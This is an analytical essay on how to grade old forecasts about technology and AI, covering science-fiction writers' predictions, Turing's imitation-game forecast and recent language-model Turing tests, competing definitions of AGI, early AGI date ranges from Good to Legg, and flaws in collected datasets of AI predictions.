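These figures cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky thought the record was respectable, because many of the predictions that came true were not obvious when they were made. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky admits he has no benchmark for what counts as a good score.

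Luu objects that a near miss is a miss. Counting the whole middle group as wrong would lower the scores in the table by at most nine points for Asimov, seven for Clarke and three for Heinlein. Luu accepts that all three would still score well above the futurists he graded.

Luu's other, more damaging complaint is that Arb gave full marks to passages he would not have counted as predictions. One said that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, which no outcome could prove wrong. Another was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Nobody has recounted the results without such passages. The set of hard, dated predictions about what technology could do is much smaller. Of its 18 clear results for the three writers together, 11 were right, but 18 results are too few to support a firm judgement.

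Neither side's percentages test calibration, because Karnofsky deliberately did not ask Arb to estimate how confident the writers were.

Graders can disagree even when they share a marking scheme. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and much the same scheme as Arb's graders used. The model and the graders gave the same mark to seven of the ten predictions that both found, and the model was generally harsher. Admirers and critics differ even more. *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, a blog post answering a critic who had gone through the same list, calls Heinlein's predictions "both bold and accurate" on the whole. Arb found only one clear success among the 17 difficult Heinlein predictions it could settle.

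### Turing's fifty years

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser listed vague wording as one of the obstacles to scoring old forecasts, but precise wording leaves room for dispute too. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years (around 2000) a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine therefore had to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time.

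Turing's prediction did not come true by 2000. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest that began in 1991, never awarded its grand prize. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by Turing's 70% limit. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes an online game in which people talked with one partner for two minutes and recognised the bots only 60% of the time. That is below Turing's limit, but players had less than half of the five minutes he specified and could not compare a bot with a human side by side.

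The later tests come closer to his conditions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which a human and a machine answered side by side for five minutes. They told some of the language models to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and recruited people from a university in New Zealand. They also describe a longer repeat of the 2025 experiment.

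| Test | System | Interrogator's choice | Time | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 with persona | human or machine, one partner | 5 minutes | 46% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | GPT-4.5 with persona | which of two is human | 5 minutes | 27% |
| same | LLaMA 3.1 with persona | which of two is human | 5 minutes | 44% |
| same | GPT-4.5 without persona | which of two is human | 5 minutes | 64% |
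| same | ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | which of two is human | 5 minutes | 77% |
| Longer repeat | GPT-5 with persona | which of two is human | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | which of two is human | no limit | 97% |

By Turing's numbers, GPT-4.5 with a persona fulfilled the forecast in 2025, about 75 years after he made it instead of 50. Without the persona, the answer depends on who counts as an "average interrogator". Paid online participants identified GPT-4.5 correctly 58% of the time, which is within Turing's limit of 70%, but undergraduates did so 72% of the time. The limit was also lenient, since ELIZA would have met it against the online participants by winning two more of its 73 games.

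Temtsin and colleagues reject the claim that language models have passed the Turing test. They say that Turing never meant his 70% as a pass mark and set no time limit for the game itself. They may well be right about the test, but Turing put both five minutes and 70% in his forecast, so anyone scoring it has to use those figures. In their 37 games, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit is not the only difference between their games and those with GPT-4.5. When the online games ran for 15 minutes instead of five, correct identifications of LLaMA 3.1 rose from 35% to 44%, still well below Turing's 70%.

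Turing's score depends heavily on which resolution date the grader chooses. Suppose "about fifty years" meant an 80% range of 1990 to 2010. If the event happened in 2014, his interval score is 20 + 10 × 4 = 60. If it happened in 2025, the score is 170. A grader who thinks it has still not happened would give him at least 190.

### Has AGI arrived?

AGI has no single definition, and by late 2026 the differences between definitions decide whether it exists. Three kinds of evidence bear on this.

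METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check.

AI systems have proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

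The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

| Definition of AGI | Reached by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|
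| "Emerging AGI" in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023): at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, since 2023 according to the paper |
| "Competent AGI" in the same paper: at least as good as the median skilled adult at such tasks | Disputed |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No |
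| Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |

The dispute in the second row is about what "a wide range" has to include. Someone who thinks first of programming, mathematics and examinations can say that AI passed the median skilled adult some time ago, while someone who thinks of complete jobs can point out that the best agent still falls short of a professional on nearly 59% of freelance projects. The same projects count against OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most work, because the agent does no more than match a professional, and on only 41% of the projects. The index also leaves out work that people do in person. The surveys' definition is stricter still, because AI fails it if people do even one task better or more cheaply.

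A forecaster who said in 2020, with 80% confidence, that AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2045 could get three different scores, depending on what counts as AGI. If the event is "emerging AGI", it came in 2023, five years before the range began, and the interval score is 17 + 10 × 5 = 67. If the event is "competent AGI", a grader who thinks it arrived in 2026 would give 37. If the event is the surveys' definition and it falls inside the range, the score is 17. The forecaster may have been too cautious or right, and nobody can tell which without knowing what "AGI" meant in 2020.

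### Better ways to grade

The most useful precaution is to set the criteria before anyone knows the outcome. Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated detailed rules for their Turing test. A Metaculus question on AGI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer examination questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. *2025 in AI predictions* argues that such concrete criteria matter more as "AGI" becomes a less useful term.

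Concrete criteria can still measure the wrong thing. In 1964, a RAND panel forecast when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether it could hold a job. A system might also do most office work yet fail the Metaculus question because it could not build the car. But forecasters who know the criteria can account for such mismatches when they choose their dates, which they can't do if a grader invents the criteria later.

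Graders of an old forecast can at least commit to a judgment before the remaining evidence comes in. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Graders should also decide in advance how much credit partial successes get. The yearly State of AI Report's *Predictions* page gives two success rates for its 69 graded forecasts, 48% on a strict count and 57% with half credit for partial successes, so readers can choose between them.

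Several graders are better than one. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* applied Arb's marking scheme to a forecast about AI, but one person did the grading in about an hour and changed several marks after hearing from a colleague. Using more graders reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias the whole group shares. Armstrong's two groups of volunteers ended up twelve points apart. It would help to recruit graders from different places and hide the forecaster's name, so that fans and critics don't know whom they are marking. The graders should work separately, and the published result should show how much they disagreed. In the 2019 grading, the volunteers disagreed most about whether a student without a computer was "rarely an issue", which suggests that the statement was too vague to be given much weight.

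When honest graders still disagree about when something happened, a scorer can try a range of arrival dates and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. If Good's artificial brain arrived in 2023, the earliest date in the AGI table, his interval score at 80% confidence is 357 instead of at least 397. Either way, he was decades too early. But the 2020 forecaster's range missed under one definition and is still open under another, so a scorer should report both results and leave that forecast out of any overall count of hits.

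## How did the early AI forecasts that gave ranges turn out?

No definition of AGI in common use puts its arrival before 2023, so the early ranges that ended before then are misses by any of these definitions. Because a count of misses means little before the event has happened, it is more informative to look at what the forecasters said, how far off they were and whether they changed their minds.

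### Good moves his window

Over about eleven years, I. J. Good made four predictions of when thinking machines would arrive. He gave his first range, 1972 to 1989, in a lecture on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He made the estimate to work out how much money artificial brains deserved. The main argument against an early date was the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion. But he thought electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineering would be far less wasteful than evolution had been.

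In 1962, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to a baby's, and educating it until it could design its own successor. He wrote that "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978", and estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion. He allowed for a tenfold error in the cost but none in the date, although a project that needs ten times the money will probably take longer too.

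Good finished a draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1963 and published it in 1965. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. This forecast sets a deadline but no earliest date, and it gives no exact probability. It failed, but if he meant 55%, his Brier score is only 0.30. Good also expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural net and to learn partly from reward and punishment, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. He was more confident about hardware, writing that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer at the time, ran at 80 million.

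Good's last date in the series was "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. He gave it in 1970, the same year he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970).

Between 1959 and 1970, Good's best guess became 15 years later, moving from 1979 to 1994, and the predicted wait grew from 20 years to 24. A harder target explains little of this change. In 1959 he already thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to being able to design a better one, and in 1965 he guessed that a machine with ordinary human abilities could become ultraintelligent for double the cost.

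He deserves some credit for revising his forecast before the first window had opened. The revision also cuts his penalty from 397 to 250, assuming 80% confidence and an arrival in 2027. But his relative uncertainty hardly changed. In 1959 the late end of his range was 2.25 times as far away as the early end, and in 1970 it was 2.4 times as far. He should have doubted his method more than that, because the goal had moved further away over those eleven years.

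Good was a statistician, so his "± 10" may have meant one standard deviation, which would give the range only about a two-in-three chance of being right. Even then, on a bell curve centred on 1994, an arrival in 2027 or later has a chance of about one in 2,000.

### Ranges measured in centuries

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) gave a much wider range, which is easy to misread. He wanted engineers to build computers that people could think with interactively. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reasoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

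Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years was for how long the partnership between people and computers would last once it had begun, in about 1965, so his range for its end is 1975 to 2465. Quoted alone, the line sounds like a forecast that AI was 10 to 500 years away. The event marking that end is also modest. A grader could argue that machines already do much problem solving of military significance. But Licklider also expected people and computers together to make the main intellectual advances throughout the period, and that has not clearly ended.

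The enormous range did not weaken his argument, because interactive computers were worth building whether people would use them for 10 years or 500. In the same paper, he gave a narrower range for engineering he understood. He expected "thinking centers", shared computers that would also do the work of libraries, in 10 or 15 years, and pictured a network of them. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, linked its first computers in 1969, but computers took much longer to do the work of libraries.

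John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" came from a similar doubt. In the 1977 article that Muehlhauser found, McCarthy explained that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The range became a stock way of saying that nobody knew. In 1978 a reporter wrote that he gave the same range for domestic robots, and by 1981 Minsky was quoting him as saying "four to 400 years".

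McCarthy may have been much more confident when he was younger. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2006 McCarthy recalled that AI had turned out harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy giving the wide range before 1977, so he seems to have learned from the 1960s to give one, though the evidence is thin.

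A range whose late end is a hundred times as far away as its early end is almost impossible to refute, and it hides the forecaster's best guess. The middle of McCarthy's range is 50 years, or 2027, if he was thinking in ratios, and about 2230 if he was thinking in years. 2027 now looks remarkably good, but he can't be credited with it because he named neither date.

### The quotation Minsky denied

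Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, may never have given the range that people most often criticize him for. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, an early mobile robot. According to Darrach, Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly asked for 15 years.

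Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called it made up. The errors in the article are good reason to believe him. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described seeing things he never saw.

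A fair scorer should therefore leave the quotation out, or at least mark it as disputed. Even without it, Minsky does not look like a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote under his own name that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

Muehlhauser thinks people also exaggerate the optimism of Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI.

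That defence is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage is about which jobs people do relatively well, so they would still have one even if machines could do every job. The defence therefore doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be technically capable of, which failed in 1980. He was also too early about chess. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would become world champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the reigning champion until 1997.

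Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often make the best-known predictions sound bolder than they were. Even neutral lists leave out qualifications. For example, *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online table, lists Good's 1965 statement as a prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, without his "more probable than not".

### What other researchers expected

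Most early AI researchers published no dates. Muehlhauser suspects that those who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. If so, the surviving forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

Some sceptics spoke up. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Two years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also made a forecast with a range, and it held up well. He wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated neural networks "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

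The best evidence about researchers who made no public forecasts is a 1972 survey reported by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence said when they expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence.

| Expected wait from 1972 | Latest date | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
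| 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | none | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the typical respondent expected human-level machines in the early 2010s, well after the end of Good's 1970 range. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, likewise found that public predictions from before 1980 look more optimistic than later ones, but predictions in a larger early survey do not.

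Even so, about 58% of respondents gave dates that had passed by the end of 2022, and they were too early. The other 42% have been right so far, but any later answer would have been. Nobody seems to have asked the 67 respondents how confident they were, so we can't tell whether those who were wrong had been sure.

Muehlhauser thinks that after fewer than 15 hours of reading he might well have believed the optimists at the time, but that after more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He can't be sure, because he already knows what happened.

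### Moravec's hardware dates

After 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as something to expect within a few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The few people who still published dates for human-level AI, including Moravec, estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer power until it reached that level.

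Vinge reports that in 1988 Moravec estimated that hardware parity, when computers are as powerful as a brain, was 10 to 40 years away, which gives a range of 1998 to 2028. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with that estimate. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues with an imaginary Moravec about such forecasts. This Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. The arithmetic is right if computing power doubles roughly every year. At that pace, even a ten-billion-fold error would move it by only about 35 years, which explains why forecasts based on hardware tend to be so precise.

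But this covers only the uncertainty about hardware. Yudkowsky grants that Moravec was almost right about one part of the calculation, for which the actual year was 2008. Strong AI did not follow in 2010, the date discussed in the dialogue. As Yudkowsky says, when a technology arrives usually depends on more facts than the one the forecaster has worked out. In Moravec's case, it also depended on someone finding the right software.

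In 1998 Moravec forecast that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. He estimated the brain's power at about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 at about $2,000 performs roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same measure, but by his own estimate of the brain he was right. Scorers should count both of his ranges as successful hardware forecasts and exclude them from any tally of AGI dates.

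### Adding a margin to a guess

Forecasters rarely explain how they chose their ranges, but the writer of an undated passage attributed to Yudkowsky did. The attribution rests on a later quotation in an online discussion. The writer's real guess for the singularity was about 2008 to 2015. He widened that range until an earlier or later arrival no longer seemed very likely, and ended up with 2005 to 2020.

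The attribution is plausible. Boys Who Cried AI quotes a 2001 prediction by Yudkowsky with the same earliest and latest dates for a self-improving AI: "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The site is an anonymous archive of failed predictions, so it is a weak source. Yudkowsky hoped to build the AI himself at the time, so the dates were partly a plan. He has since disowned what he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

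Widening the guess from a 7-year range to a 15-year range still left it ending too early. Someone who starts from a best guess and widens it only until the remaining dates feel unlikely is still relying on the beliefs that produced the guess. If those beliefs are wrong, a few extra years at each end won't help much.

### Legg's 90%

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave a much more detailed forecast. In December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, 2028 as the average of his distribution, and 2018 to 2036 as his 90% range. The average was later than the most likely year because he put a good deal of probability on the 2030s. By then he had been predicting 2025 for ten years.

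Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected to Legg's 90% confidence in his range. He argued that people with similar knowledge disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be so sure. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that he had probably asked a biased selection of people. This matters because a 90% range should also allow for the chance that the forecaster's whole approach is mistaken.

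In later posts Legg kept the same two dates and described his forecast as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. These details are enough to reconstruct the rest of the forecast. Counting from the start of 2010, he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by about the end of 2026, with about a 2% chance of arriving before 2018 and about a 10% chance of arriving after 2036. A scorer who assumed 5% at each end would penalize him 20 points for each year after 2036 that AGI took to arrive, when the correct penalty is about 10.

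His range is still open, but his 2009 distribution gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the same distribution implies about an 80% chance that it will come by 2036, down from the original 90%. This calculation ignores everything people have learnt about AI since 2009.

Legg's forecast has barely moved. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now sees an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. Whether his 2009 forecast was early or late could depend on which of the two he meant by "roughly human level". He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

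His shorter-term hardware forecast was close. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The leading machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and another exceeded that speed in 2022.

### Width and the case of Vinge

The table lists all these forecasts. The ratio is the number of years from the forecast to the end of the range divided by the number of years to its start, so a range of 10 to 40 years has a ratio of 4.

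| Forecast | Event | Range | Far end ÷ near end | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | 2.25 | closed and missed |
| Licklider, 1960 | machines alone do much military problem solving | 1975–2465 | 34 | too wide to fail |
| Good, 1962 | intelligence explosion | 1978 only | none | closed and missed |
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | no near end | closed and missed |
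| Minsky, 1970 (denied) | average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | 2.7 | closed and missed |
| Good, 1970 | ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 2.4 | closed and missed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | intelligent machines | 1982–2477 | 100 | too wide to fail |
| Moravec, 1988 | hardware as powerful as a brain | 1998–2028 | 4 | hit, on his figures |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 3.1 | still open |
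| Moravec, 1998 | the same in cheap machines | 2020–2029 | 1.4 | hit, on his figures |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | self-improving AI | 2005–2020 | 4.8 | closed and missed |
| Legg, 2009 | roughly human-level AGI | 2018–2036 | 3.0 | still open |

All the ranges that have closed ended too soon. Good's 1959 range was his estimate multiplied or divided by 1½, and he would have needed a factor of 3.4 to include an arrival in 2027. Narrowness was only part of the problem, because Yudkowsky's failed range was proportionally wider than Vinge's or Legg's. Theirs are still open mainly because they started and ended further ahead of the prediction. Vinge's began 12 years after he made it, compared with only four years for Yudkowsky's.

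The rows are also not independent evidence. Four of them are forecasts by Good, and Vinge quoted Good's 1965 argument and cited Moravec's hardware estimate.

Vinge's range is the notable open case because it is old, gives calendar years and can still fail within a few years. Its early end has already proved right, although others expected faster progress. Good's last range, for example, would have allowed superhuman machines from 1984. Vinge also did not change his dates, as Good repeatedly did. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told friends who asked whether the world was on schedule that he still thought so, provided no catastrophe intervened.

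Vinge's range is still open, but it may be less likely to succeed than it was in 1993. Suppose he gave it an 80% chance, spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, with 10% before and 10% after. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed, leaving about 12% of his original probability inside the range and 10% after it. The chance of success has therefore fallen to a little over one half. The recent speed of AI progress, which is evidence he didn't have, is a reason to put it higher.

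The outcome may also depend on which of Vinge's descriptions a grader uses. In 1993 he wrote of "greater-than-human intelligence", which some people might say describes a system that outperforms specialists in mathematics and programming. In 2010 he described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI system meets that standard yet, and only four years of his range are left.

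## What did studies of collected AGI dates find?

The forecasts in the last section are famous and may not be typical. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for a systematic search of the literature. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including philosophical arguments that it was impossible. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

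The 95 statements took many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He counted each survey as one entry and used the median expert's date. If someone's only estimate was for machines somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post from August 2012, Armstrong called some of these choices "somewhat arbitrary". For example, he had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or a deadline.

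Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, concluded that forecasters disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years between predictions common. They also concluded that many forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others.

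The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. That comparison is weaker than it looks because predictions of a long wait were unlikely to be among the failures. For example, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 22 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. But AGI forecasters are predicting the date of a single event, and they get no feedback until it happens. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people can predict "grind", meaning progress that needs only work and money, much better than insight. Moravec's successful hardware dates were forecasts of grind. These arguments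 don't depend on the 95 dates, but they can't be used to estimate how large the errors should be.

### What the midpoints removed

A midpoint preserves neither the width of a forecaster's range nor the confidence behind it, and a test of calibration needs both.

Under Armstrong's rule, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017. Anyone checking that date in 2026 would count the prediction as failed, although the range runs to the end of 2030. Vinge also wrote "within thirty years" in the same paper, which gives 2023 if read as a deadline, or 2008 if read as a range and reduced to its midpoint. The dataset could therefore list the paper under 2008, 2017 or 2023, a spread of 15 years.

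Recording only the midpoint loses even more information when a range has a stated probability. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years for the wait until machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The midpoint is 65 years, or about 2080, so his forecast would get the same entry as one from someone who was certain of 2080. The midpoint also leaves out his admission that on another day he might well have said 15 to 90 years, which would move it about 12 years earlier.

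The dataset doesn't include forecasters' ranges, so it can't show whether AGI forecasters were overprecise. Armstrong and Sotala wanted to compare dates, and few forecasters had stated a probability anyway. Keeping the ranges would not have been enough, since every range that ends before AGI arrives is a miss. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) list expert overconfidence among the lessons in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, but they draw it from case studies of five well-known predictions.

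### From 95 predictions to 65

AI Impacts later edited the dataset down to 65 predictions. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, statements that weren't about general AI, and some entries from sources that had collected predictions in a biased way. It also removed survey results, because the median of many answers differs in kind from one person's public statement, and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

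The changes left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030 and moved the mean from 2040 to 2046. A few far-off dates have a large effect on the mean. One entry in the original list was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he disowned when he released the file.

AI Impacts also read the statements differently, recording the latest year in which a statement implied that AI was still unlikely and the earliest year by which it implied that AI was likely, with 50% as the dividing line. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "no AI by 2080" gives only the first. The median was 2033 for the first measure and 2037 for the second.

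This method fixes one problem with midpoints, which put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. But if an interviewer asks only about 2060, someone who expects AI by 2020 will say yes, and the dataset will record their prediction as 2060. The two years also aren't the ends of a credible interval, so the revised dataset can't test calibration either.

### Were the experts experts?

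In 2016 Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, noticed that the published dataset had no column saying who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison to a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One label in that column, "expert authority", seemed to Grace to mean that the date rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, either the forecaster's own or someone else's. This label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

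The mistake put Good, Moravec and Kurzweil in both groups, because they had cited reasons on some occasions and not on others. Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the quotation that Minsky denied, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so the label was somewhat related to expertise, but not enough to support the original conclusion, which the 2014 sequel had repeated. Nobody has shown that the experts were more accurate, either, because AGI has not arrived.

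AI Impacts made a better comparison by sorting the forecasters by type of work. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general AI. The last two columns, which include predictions from before 2000, come from Armstrong's reanalysis of the groups after Grace found the error.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date, predictions since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
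|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The futurists and "others" are too few to say much about. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more interesting, although a colleague of Grace's did the sorting quickly, mostly from his own knowledge of the people. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher, according to Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

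Grace suggested three explanations for why AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than other groups. They may know something that others don't, they may underestimate how long their own projects will take, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to enter the field. She thought the last must explain some of the gap, but she couldn't tell how much from the shapes of the groups' distributions. The date AGI arrives will be some evidence about whether the AGI researchers knew more. If it comes before 2042, it will be closer to their median, though they could also have been right by luck.

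### Is AI always twenty years away?

After the reanalysis, Armstrong still saw a clear tendency, in every group except "others", to predict that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years, but the predictions look less tightly clustered than before. In the original data, 36% of all predictions fell in the ten years from 16 to 25 years ahead, while the same share was spread over fifteen years in the revised data. Part of the change may be because AI Impacts read dates differently.

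AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* calls the evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead weak, and finds little sign that a bias causes any such cluster. Muehlhauser suspects that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon when nobody can see a clear path, and more than 50 seems overconfident. He judged by eye that the median AGI forecast had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

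A different theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Kelly said Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and had found that each date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

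Armstrong and Sotala tested the theory on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Twelve of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They did not calculate how many would do so by chance, so the count alone is weak evidence for or against the theory.

The correlation between age and predicted wait is stronger evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. If the law held and people expected to live to eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten, so the correlation would be strongly negative. AI Impacts found −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts points out in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that the law may still hold for predictions about copying minds, since that would save people from death more directly.

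### Whose dates get published

The original dataset counted Michie's 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists as a single prediction. AI Impacts left surveys out of its revised dataset, which made it more consistent but no more representative. The revised dataset has only six public predictions from before 1980. All six gave waits shorter than the collection's median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Michie's survey was less optimistic and covered about eleven times as many people.

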